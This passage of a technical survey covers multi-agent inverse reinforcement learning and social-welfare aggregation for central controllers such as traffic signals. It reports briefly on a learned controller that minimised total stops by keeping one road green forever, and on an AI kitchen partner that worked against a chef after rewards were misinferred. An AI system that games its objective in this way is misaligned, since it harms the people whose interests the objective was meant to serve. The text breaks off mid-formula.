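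They tested it in three simulated worlds. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems worth six times as much. They can collect purple gems only if both are standing on purple gems at the same moment. In Overcooked, two agents cook and serve soup. In the highway test, four cars cross an intersection. The table shows average total returns, except for Gems, where it shows average returns per agent.

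| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Marginalised values | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Values for joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Separate single-agent IRL | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Method of Yu and colleagues | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

The method using marginalised values earned returns close to the experts' in two worlds and about half the experts' return in Overcooked. It also needed fewer training episodes than the other methods. In the highway test, it needed 10,000, while the method using values over joint actions needed 43,000. The poor results for Yu and colleagues' method come from one team's implementation, and Fu and colleagues found that a closely related method did well in Keep-Away.

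Haynam and colleagues report that the rewards they inferred were also much closer to the true ones. But the experts were trained programs that already cooperated, so the records contained many of the joint actions that a controller would want, such as two agents standing on purple gems. The learned agents also played with the partners they had trained with. For agents who never cooperate, the method would have the same problem as any other that constrains only averages, and its preference for certain kinds of reward function would determine whatever the averages left open.

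### Agents who do not know each other's goals

In an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a good response to what the others actually do. People who have just started working together may not know one another well enough to respond this way. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) instead assumes that each agent guesses its teammates' goals from their behaviour and updates the guess as they work together.

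Their observer starts with a list of possible reward profiles. At each point in the record, it estimates how likely each profile would have seemed to a teammate, given the agent's actions up to then. It then infers each agent's reward by maximum entropy IRL, using simulated teammates that act on those changing probabilities.

This can prevent a misinterpretation that equilibrium methods are prone to. Suppose an operator holds cars back for ten minutes because a new neighbour seems to want a clear road, then stops when it becomes obvious that the neighbour doesn't. A method that assumes the operator knew the neighbour's goal all along has to attribute those ten minutes of holding cars back to a preference or a mistake.

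Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath tested the method on two simulated agents in a search-and-rescue task and recovered the rewards of agents with known and unknown teammates. The results depended heavily on the choice of starting profiles. If no profile resembles a teammate's actual reward, the observer will misjudge the other agent's beliefs about that teammate and may attribute the resulting behaviour to that agent's reward.

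### Narrower rewards, or a part in the game

Another remedy, suggested by the auction, is to allow only rewards with a few unknown numbers. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which noisy equilibrium play determines a reward uniquely in a Markov game. When those conditions fail, its algorithm returns the set of rewards that fit the play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates how noisy the players are. It assumes the transition probabilities are known, fixes the overall size of the reward by convention, and requires the players' choices to be informative enough to determine every unknown number.

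For two defectors, the observer could assume that each player's reward is one amount for defecting plus another for the other's cooperation. This reduces the unknowns for each player from four to two, but only the amount for defecting affects the player's choices. However few unknowns there are, each has to influence behaviour. Both papers concern competitive games, which are the least promising for a central controller. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the equally weighted sum of their rewards is the same whatever they do.

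*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer take part, as a learner interacting with an expert whose reward it does not know. An inner loop infers the expert's reward from its responses, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's own policy to earn more reward. As the learner changes its behaviour, it sees the expert respond to situations that would not have arisen otherwise. For traffic, this would mean running one signal differently for a while and watching how the neighbouring operators react, though their reactions would not necessarily reveal how much they gain or lose from the change.

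If the ambiguity remains, the observer can pass it on to the controller's designers. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit observed equilibrium play. Suppose the designers think the two defectors are in the prisoner's dilemma with probability $q$ and in the independent game otherwise. The expected total is 2 if both players defect, $1 + 4q$ if only one does, and $6q$ if both cooperate. The controller should leave the players alone if $q$ is below 25%, have one of them cooperate if $q$ is between 25% and 50%, and have both cooperate if $q$ is above 50%. Further records of mutual defection would not change $q$, because perfectly rational players would defect in either game.

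## Separating an agent's own interests from its concern for others

Summing the agents' rewards counts an agent's interests more than once when other agents also care about them, even if an observer has recovered every reward exactly. The size of the distortion depends on how much each agent cares about the others.

### What a plain sum does

Villin and Dimitrakakis describe each agent's concern for others with a single number, its altruism level $\lambda_i$. Let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s intrinsic reward, the part that concerns its own interests. The reward it acts on, called its effective reward, is

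$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\, m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards. An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ is indifferent to the others, and one with a negative level wants them to do badly. At $\lambda_i = 1$, the agent cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own. Among four signals, this gives each neighbour a third of the weight that the agent gives itself.

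IRL infers effective rewards, since those are what the agents act on. For two agents, their sum is

$$R_1 + R_2 = (1+\lambda_2)\,r_1 + (1+\lambda_1)\,r_2.$$

How much an agent's interests count therefore depends on the other agent's altruism, not on its own.

| Altruism of agent 1 | Altruism of agent 2 | Weight on agent 1's interests | Weight on agent 2's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
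| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In a plain sum of the agents' inferred rewards, agent 2's interests count double if agent 1 is kind and agent 2 is selfish. If agent 1 is hostile, agent 2's interests can drop out of the sum or even count negatively. When both agents' levels of concern for each other are −1, the sum is zero whatever they do, so the controller has nothing to maximise. A plain sum is harmless when all the agents have the same level above −1, because this only changes its scale.

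Double counting can change a decision. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) gives an example in which person 1 cares only about their own welfare and person 2 has an altruism level of 0.5.

| Option | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | Total welfare | Person 2's effective reward | Total of effective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

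Total welfare is higher under x, but the sum of the effective rewards is higher under y. Person 2 would choose x, so counting her concern for person 1 leads the controller to choose the option she likes less. Giving person 1's effective reward half the weight of person 2's would correct the sum, but the controller needs person 2's altruism level to calculate that weight.

### Why it helps to watch agents with different partners

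Villin and Dimitrakakis first ask what an observer could learn from perfect knowledge of the agents' policies, assuming a noisy equilibrium with known $\beta$. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \lambda_i\,\bar m_i(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - V_i(s),$$

where $\bar m_i(s)$ is the value of $m_i$ to expect in state $s$, given the other agents' policies. The term with $\lambda_i$ is the same whichever action agent $i$ takes. Concern for others can therefore affect its choice only through the states that the action leads to. If the agents always faced the same state, their behaviour would reveal nothing about their altruism.

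This follows from the assumption that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the assumption harmless because the state can include the results of interactions. For the two drivers at the crossing, a crash would be a state they enter after both go.

With only one group, potential shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows every $\lambda_i$. Observing a second group can remove this ambiguity. In the earlier example of shaping, the signal's inferred reward fitted its behaviour only while the neighbour held cars back. An observer who also sees the signal with a neighbour that releases its cars can reject that shaped reward, because it predicts the wrong behaviour there.

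The two groups must differ enough in how the other agents' behaviour changes the transitions. Villin and Dimitrakakis express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix. For each action of agent $i$, they put $I-\gamma P$ for the first group next to $I-\gamma P$ for the second, then stack the results for all actions. With $|S|$ states, the matrix must have rank $2|S|-1$, the highest possible, so that only a constant potential fits both groups.

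If agent $i$ is selfish, this determines its intrinsic reward up to a constant. Otherwise, changes to its partners' rewards might still offset a change to its own reward in some states. This cannot happen if every agent appears in two groups that meet the condition.

One extra agent is enough to form the groups. With five operators for four signals, the observer could watch operators 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, then 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 1, 3, 4 and 5, so that each operator appears in at least two groups. But the transitions must not depend on which operator has which position, so this design suits similar junctions better than a mixture of highway junctions and side streets.

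### When the altruism levels are unknown

Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that even when the observer does not know $\lambda_i$, the same groups are enough to determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. In the proof, they suppose that the observer has the wrong $\lambda_i$ and consider three ways the error might go unnoticed.

1. A change in agent $i$'s values might hide it. But the matrix condition allows the values to change only by a constant, while the error has different effects in different states.
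2. A change in agent $i$'s own intrinsic reward might hide it. But the necessary change depends on how well its partners are doing, which generally differs between groups, and agent $i$ has the same intrinsic reward in all of them.
3. A change in the partners' intrinsic rewards might hide it. If the observer doubles $\lambda_i$, halving the partners' rewards keeps agent $i$'s behaviour the same. But it also changes how the partners themselves should behave.

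This argument does not cover the case in which all the altruism levels change together. Suppose three operators, working in pairs, have the same intrinsic reward $r$, which depends only on the state. If their altruism levels are 1, 2 and 3, their effective rewards are $2r$, $3r$ and $4r$. Levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 with an intrinsic reward of $2r$ give the same effective rewards, so every pair behaves the same way. The pairs can still meet the matrix condition, because operators with stronger effective rewards choose less randomly. The ambiguity does not affect the controller here, since it maximises $r$ either way.

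A more serious problem is the assumption that all the agents have the same $\beta$. Suppose two operators both have an altruism level of 1, but operator 1's $\beta$ is twice operator 2's. An observer who assumes they are equally reliable will find that altruism levels of 2 and 0.5 fit perfectly, and will overestimate operator 1's intrinsic reward by a factor of two relative to operator 2's. Operator 1 will seem to have stronger interests and to be kinder, when it only makes fewer mistakes. Changing partners does not expose this error.

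The method also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Both assumptions are doubtful for people who have just changed partners. An operator may help a friend but not a stranger. The two groups then show different altruism levels, and the comparison no longer works.

### Two ways to estimate the rewards

Real records are limited, and Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the matrix condition is hard to check in practice. They therefore use Bayesian inference to combine records from whatever groups are available.

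The direct method tries many combinations of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels. For each one, it computes the noisy equilibrium in every group and checks how probable the recorded actions would be under that equilibrium. This takes a lot of computing because each combination requires new equilibria.

The other method first infers a range of plausible policies for each group from the record, then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly stable. A reward's probability falls exponentially as the gap, a measure of instability, grows. One version of the gap is the most that any agent could gain if it alone changed its policy. The other, the policy stability gap, compares each agent's policy with the Boltzmann response to its partners' current policies. This second version takes much less computation because it doesn't require computing an equilibrium or a best response.

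The policy-first method does not require agents to be exactly at an equilibrium, but Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether either gap captures how people are actually irrational.

### Tests on random games and in a kitchen

The main test used randomly generated Markov games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players came from a pool of four agents, which allowed four different groups of three. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. For comparison, Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted the methods of Haynam and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues to the altruism model. The table shows the errors. Random guessing would give an expected altruism error of 1.

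| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first, stability gap | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Policy first, gain from deviating | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Policy first, stability gap | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| Policy first, gain from deviating | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Haynam and colleagues | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
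| Yu and colleagues | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

Watching four groups instead of one cut the best method's altruism error by a factor of about 15, without using more data. The two earlier methods used only one group, so the fairest comparison is with the new methods' one-group results. The direct method and the stability-gap version still beat both earlier methods, but the version based on the gain from deviating estimated altruism less accurately than Haynam and colleagues' method.

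The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. It probably benefited from its prior and from being given the rewards' range of 0 to 1. In further tests with a nearly uniform prior over rewards, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guessing. The direct method was also slow, taking about 6,200 seconds compared with 384 for the policy-first method with the stability gap. In games with four players, it performed worse as the amount of data grew.

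The agents in these games were very noisy. Their $\beta$ was 0.1, so they would choose the better of two actions that differ in value by 1 only about 52% of the time. Inference became harder when behaviour was almost random or almost deterministic, so the hand-written traffic rules of 2010, which never vary, would be difficult.

A second test used a simplified version of Overcooked with 3,420 states and three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. Chef 1 was rewarded for delivering soup, chef 2 for cooking and delivering it, and chef 3 for cooking it. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 trajectories, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef in the first pair with an AI partner. The AI maximised the replaced chef's inferred intrinsic reward plus $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ times the remaining chef's, with $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$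 ranging from −8 to 8. At $\lambda_{\text{AI}} = 1$, the AI's objective is the equally weighted sum that a central controller would use, although the AI controlled only one of the two chefs.

The last column of the table shows how far the remaining chef's results were from those with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Pairs observed | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the remaining chef's value |
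|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first, stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy first, stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Haynam and colleagues | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | – | 0.548 |

With records of all three pairs, the AI could be made helpful or hostile to almost any degree, even though it had learned only from chefs who were never kind. With rewards inferred by Haynam and colleagues' method, raising $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ to make the AI kinder did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made that chef worse off, so the AI was in effect acting as an adversary.

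This can happen because $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ multiplies any mistake about what the partner wants. If the inferred reward wrongly implies that chef 2 likes soup to stay in the pot, an AI that gives chef 2's interests eight times the weight of its own will try hard to keep it there. The same problem can arise when a central controller gives one agent a large weight.

Both tests used only simulated agents that followed the altruism model. The results therefore show how well the methods recover rewards when the model is right, but not whether the model describes people.

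### Should concern for others count at all?

Once the observer has separated intrinsic rewards from altruism levels, the controller's designers must decide whether to use the altruism levels. Adding only the intrinsic rewards removes all of the agents' concern for others, kind or hostile, from the joint objective. Moral philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether this is right.

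The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum, even when they are a person's considered preferences. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Another utilitarian could reply that the sadist's satisfaction need not be excluded, because the sum already includes the victim's suffering. But in the altruism model, including the victim gives no protection against an agent with an altruism level of −1, because that agent entirely cancels the other agent's interests.

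BLTC Research explains Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which concern what I do or get, and external preferences, which concern what other people do or get. Dworkin wants a utilitarian calculation to ignore external preferences, whether kind or malicious, because otherwise some people count more than once. Malicious preferences cancel other people's preferences instead of double counting them, as when my wish that you be poor is set against your wish to be rich.

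*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) examines this argument through the case of Sarah, whose preference is valued twice. The paper leaves open how this affects the sum and bases the objection on the moral inconsistency of valuing one person's preference twice. For two agents, the altruism model gives the exact effect on the sum, which is to make Sarah's weight 1 plus the other agent's altruism level.

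The same paper also questions Dworkin's argument about a Nazi who prefers a theory of justice that treats people unequally. Dworkin thinks utilitarians contradict themselves if they count this preference. The paper replies that this is not clear, because even if the preference prevailed, the justification would still be utilitarian, which undermines the Nazi's claim that the theory is true in its own right. It also objects that Dworkin's argument could justify so many individual rights that the idea of a right becomes trivial.

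Ng agrees that some concern for others should be left out of the sum, but thinks that Dworkin and Harsanyi exclude too much. If a mother grieves when her child dies, her own welfare falls, and Ng would count her grief like any other suffering. But people may also help others even when doing so lowers their own welfare overall, after allowing for the pleasure of helping. Ng would exclude this pure concern for others, because the sum already includes the welfare of the people they want to help.

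Some economists doubt that pure concern for others exists. To persuade them, Ng imagines a devil who makes you press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. You will remember nothing afterwards, so you cannot feel guilty or proud. Ng expects most people to press the second button, although it makes them slightly less happy.

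Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also believes in genuine altruism, and uses it to argue against measuring utility by happiness. He writes that parents who make sacrifices mainly want their children to be happy, and that any pleasure they get from helping is secondary. Ng accepts this account of people's motives but draws the opposite conclusion, because adding up preferences that include other people's welfare counts that welfare more than once. According to Ng, Harsanyi elsewhere excluded all external preferences from the social sum, including altruistic ones.

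A controller cannot work out from behaviour alone how to apply Ng's distinction. In the earlier choice between x and y, if person 2's concern for person 1 is pure, total welfare is 9 under x and 8 under y, so the controller should choose x. If she feels happier when person 1 does well, and the altruism level of 0.5 measures that feeling, the totals are 10 and 11, so it should choose y. She makes the same choices in both cases, so the designers would need to ask her how she feels or find other evidence of it.

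Personal preferences can also be based on external ones, a case that Chang (2000) treats separately in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. For example, an operator might hold traffic back on one road out of dislike for the people who live there. If those residents are not among the agents in the model, this hostility becomes part of the operator's intrinsic reward, and removing $\lambda$ does not remove it.

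A controller that excludes concern for others can also overrule a choice that everyone supports. Suppose a parent has an altruism level of 2 towards a child, and the child's level is 0. Option A gives the parent 3 units of intrinsic reward and the child none, while option B gives the parent none and the child 2.

| | Parent's effective reward | Child's effective reward | Sum of intrinsic rewards |
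|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Option B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both agents prefer B, but a controller that adds intrinsic rewards chooses A. Ng could reply that A produces more welfare, unless the parent would be happier with B. That reply will not convince someone who thinks people are entitled to make sacrifices. With two agents and no malice, this conflict can arise only if one of them has an altruism level above 1. Otherwise, any option that both strictly prefer also has the higher sum of intrinsic rewards.

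## Putting the rewards on a common scale and choosing the weights

Whichever parts of the agents' rewards the designers decide to count, the controller has to add rewards from different agents, and the agents' behaviour does not show how these rewards compare. At best, behaviour determines each agent's reward up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 2, or adding 10 to each, would not change its best policy.

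Multiplying an agent's reward by a positive constant doesn't change that agent's best policy, but it may change the controller's. Suppose a junction can give one green light, to either road A or road B. The light is worth 1 to agent A if road A gets it, and 1.5 to agent B if road B does. A controller that maximises the sum of the two rewards gives the light to road B, but if agent A's reward is doubled, it gives the light to road A.

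| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Sum | Sum with A's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green for road A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Green for road B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Doubling agent A's rewards switches the controller from always choosing road B to always choosing road A. Agent A's behaviour doesn't change, because it prefers green for its own road either way. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes this as a major shortcoming of adding inferred rewards.

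Adding a constant to an agent's rewards doesn't affect the choice here, because it raises both roads' totals equally. Only the multiplier matters, and it has the same effect as a weight, so doubling either agent A's rewards or its weight raises road A's total from 1 to 2. Weighting all agents equally therefore has no definite meaning until someone has fixed the scales of their rewards.

### Ways to set the scales

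A rule for setting the scales makes some quantity equal for every agent, so choosing a rule involves a judgement about how the agents' interests compare.

| Rule | What it makes equal | What it assumes about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | The gap between best and worst outcome | They all have the same amount at stake |
| Equal variance | The spread of rewards over all options | Their rewards vary equally across the options |
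| The solver's bound | The largest reward the program allows | Their strongest likes and dislikes are equal |
| An outside measure | The value of one unit, such as a minute of delay | A minute matters equally to all of them |

The equal-range rule gives each agent's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. Economists call the sum of rewards scaled this way relative utilitarianism. In the example, each agent's reward for its own road becomes 1, so the two roads tie, and they would still tie if road B led to a hospital and road A to a car park. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the rule but acknowledge that it rests on a normative judgement. The rule treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not.

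The result also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose we add the option of closing the junction, which nobody would choose and which is worth −1 to agent A and 0 to agent B. Agent A's rewards now span 2 units, so after scaling, agent A gains only 0.5 when the light goes to road A instead of road B. Agent B still gains 1 from the opposite choice, so adding the closure option gives road B the light.

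Dhillon and Mertens (1999) accept this consequence in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They derive the rule from weakened versions of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no fully satisfactory voting rule exists. They argue that if comparisons between people must rest on preferences alone, the only evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another is how both compare with other options.

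Scaling the rewards afresh for each decision does not solve the problem, because any rule of this family can then recommend X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows. For example, if each agent's rewards are scaled to range from 0 to 1, a choice between two options becomes a majority vote, since each agent gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. If three agents rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. To avoid such cycles, the designers have to set the scales once, across all the situations the controller might face.

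The same paper argues for equal variance on the grounds that it comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. An example with two operators and four plans for the network shows how equal variance differs from equal ranges.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both operators' rewards already run from 0 to 1, so the equal-range rule leaves them unchanged, and plan Q has the higher total, 1.1 to 1. But operator 1's rewards have a smaller standard deviation than operator 2's, 0.42 against 0.5, because operator 1 values three of the four plans almost equally. Dividing each operator's rewards by their standard deviation gives plan P the higher total, 2.38 to 2.24.

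The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical as the equal-range rule. Symmetry alone therefore cannot settle which rule is fair. One of Sen's examples gives the worst option 0 and scales the rest to add up to 1. Plan P also wins under this rule, by 0.91 to 0.59.

In the 2010 experiment, the linear program's bound set the scale. This resembles the equal-range rule but applies to the rewards of single steps rather than to their averages. The difference is large if some agents have little influence over their queues. Suppose two signals both have a reward of 1 for a short queue and −1 for a long one. The first can keep its queue short between 10% and 90% of the time, so its average reward can range from −0.8 to 0.8. The second can only vary this share between 50% and 60%, so its average ranges from 0 to 0.2. Equalising the ranges of these averages would multiply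 the second signal's rewards by eight relative to the first's.

An outside measure, such as minutes of delay, adds information that the rewards do not contain. If an extra minute of delay on its own road lowers agent A's reward by 0.1 and agent B's by 0.25, the green light is worth 10 minutes to agent A and 6 to agent B, so road A should get it. This conversion gives the same answer however the solver scaled the rewards. It requires agents who care about delay and designers who are willing to count a minute of delay equally on both roads.

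A shared unit does not guarantee a fair result. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a crossing whose controller minimises the total number of stops cars make. When both roads are busy, the lowest total comes from keeping one road green forever. Cars on that road never stop, and each car on the other road adds only one stop to the total because it never moves again. A learning controller found this solution in the paper's simulation.

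### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A joint policy for the traffic signals is a lottery because nobody knows exactly which cars will arrive. Karni and Weymark's version of the theorem has four assumptions.

1. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, one can attach a number to each outcome so that the individual always prefers the lottery with the higher average.
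2. The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the planner.
4. For each individual, there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not.

Let $v_i(p)$ be the expected utility of lottery $p$ for individual $i$, and $v_0(p)$ its expected utility for the planner. Then there are unique positive weights $w_i$ and a unique constant $c$ such that, for every lottery,

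$$v_0(p) = \sum_{i} w_i\, v_i(p) + c.$$

The proof starts from the third assumption, which implies that two lotteries are equally good for the planner if every individual gets the same utility from both. The planner's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The same is true of the planner. The only functions of the individual utilities that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

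The theorem assumes a planner who already ranks every lottery and proves that some set of weights describes that ranking, but it does not determine the weights. A planner who counts agent A's utility a thousand times as heavily as agent B's can satisfy all four assumptions. The weights are also unique only for a given choice of scales, since doubling agent A's utilities halves its weight. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes this as a failure of identification, because the planner's choices reveal only the product of each weight and a scale.

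### Objections to the theorem

The economist Peter Diamond questioned one of the assumptions, that a planner should maximise expected utility. Mononen gives Diamond's example, in which one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. A planner who treats both people alike is indifferent between these options. If the planner also maximises expected utility, they must be indifferent between either option and a coin toss to choose between them. But the toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, which seems fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that a planner who prefers the toss to both of its results will want to toss again after every toss.

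Others accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being. Sen and John Weymark point out that the utilities in the theorem only represent preferences between lotteries. Suppose an operator is indifferent between a medium queue for certain and an even chance of a short or a long one. The theorem's utility scale must then put the medium queue exactly halfway between the other two. But if the operator dislikes risk, the medium queue's contribution to their well-being may be below the halfway point, and they may like it as much as the gamble only because it is certain, so a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being.

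Harsanyi replied that if planners should maximise this sum anyway, refusing to call it welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the word "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using preferences between lotteries. On this view, the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the theorem by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

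The replies still do not determine the weights. Greaves grants that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, because the theorem does not make one person's unit of utility equal to another's. IRL models likewise assume that agents maximise expected reward, so an inferred reward is at best a utility in Harsanyi's sense and shares no common unit with other agents' rewards.

### Where the weights can come from

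The simplest way to choose the weights is to let whoever runs the network decide. Natarajan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the two signals near the highway, because traffic there is denser, but they report no results with unequal weights. In their experiment, only the hand-written rules give the highway priority.

Unlike such a rule, a weight applies to a signal's entire reward, so doubling the weight also doubles the importance of the queues on the side street. To favour only the highway traffic, the manager would have to change the signal's reward.

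A weight is easiest to choose when the rewards share a unit. If all rewards are in minutes of delay, a weight of 2 for the highway means the controller will allow up to two minutes of delay elsewhere to save one on the highway. A manager can judge whether that is reasonable. On the solver's scale, the same weight means the highway signals' largest possible reward counts twice as much as any other agent's, which is much harder to assess.

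The weights can also be inferred from a coordinator's past choices. Suppose the designers have inferred both agents' rewards from when they acted alone, and also have records from a traffic centre that later directed them. If the centre gave road B the light when the light was worth 1 to agent A and 1.5 to agent B, then $w_A$ is at most $1.5\,w_B$. If it gave road A the light when the values were 1 and 0.8, then $w_A$ is at least $0.8\,w_B$. The ratio $w_A/w_B$ is therefore between 0.8 and 1.5, and further choices would narrow this range.

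The arbitrary scales don't affect the controller's decisions here. If the solver had made agent A's rewards twice as large, the same choices would put the ratio between 0.4 and 0.75, which would offset the change. Karni and Weymark describe this general approach, in which the ratio of two weights shows how an observer converts one person's gains into another's. They add that the weights depend on how one represents each person's utility, so they don't measure how much each person matters.

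The method learns from a coordinator's choices, so it can't be used when the agents acted without a coordinator. It also copies any favouritism in those choices. The designers can't easily infer both the weights and the rewards from the same record either, a problem that Natarajan and colleagues leave for future work.

A coordinator who protects the worst-off agent reveals more about how it compares agents than one who maximises a sum. Suppose the traffic centre always helps the road it considers worse off, and switches from road A to road B when 10 cars are waiting on A and 15 on B. The switch shows that the centre considers those two queues equally bad, which gives a direct comparison between the agents. Mononen proves more generally that if a planner maximises a mixture of the average and lowest utilities, its choices between lotteries determine the weights and a common scale, unless the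 mixture consists only of the average.

Korecki and colleagues get their weights from votes. Every five seconds, their simulated controller polls the drivers approaching the junction about which objective to pursue. Each objective's weight is either its share of the vote, or 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. This gives every driver an equal vote, however much the driver has at stake.

Even with the votes, the controller needs a common scale, because it still has to combine action values from different objectives. Korecki and colleagues use the softmax function, which is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, to turn each objective's action values into positive scores that add up to 1. With two actions, doubling the difference in their values from 1 to 2 raises the better one's score only from 0.73 to 0.88. This limits the influence of large rewards, but doubling an objective's rewards can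 still change the decision.

### Maximin and Nash welfare

A controller does not have to maximise a weighted sum. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected return under joint policy $\pi$. The maximin rule makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, and the Nash welfare rule maximises the product of the agents' gains over some baseline $d_i$:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_i\, J_i(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\, \prod_i \big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

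The difference appears when the two roads can share the green light over time. If road A has the green light for a share $x$ of the time, agent A's average reward is $x$ and agent B's is $1.5(1-x)$. The table shows road A's share under each rule, with both baselines at zero.

| Rule | Original rewards | A's rewards doubled | 1 added to all of A's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 100% | 0% |
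| Maximin | 60% | 43% | 20% |
| Nash welfare | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Maximin also depends on the scale, but in the opposite direction from the sum. Doubling agent A's rewards makes it seem better off, so it gets less green time. Doubling doesn't change the best policy under Nash welfare, because it multiplies the product by 2 for every policy. But adding 1 to agent A's rewards makes it seem well off even at a constant red light, so all the green time goes to road B.

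Nash welfare needs a baseline for each agent. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the baseline is what each person would get if they failed to agree. Here, a natural choice is each agent's average reward before the controller took over, because adding a constant to an agent's rewards would then raise its return and its baseline equally.

This choice protects whoever was already doing well. Suppose driver A always goes and driver B always stops, so their baselines are 5 and 1. Every other policy would give A less than 5, the highest reward in the table, so a rule that lets no one fall below their baseline would change nothing, even though the total would rise from 6 to 8 if both drivers stopped.

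### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid scales by using only each agent's ranking of the possible policies. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the system spends in each state-action pair. An agent's return is the sum of these shares, weighted by the agent's rewards. The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid called a polytope.

An agent's rank for a policy $\pi$ is the fraction of the polytope that the agent likes no better than $\pi$:

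$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in \mathcal{O} : \langle x, R_i\rangle \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})},$$

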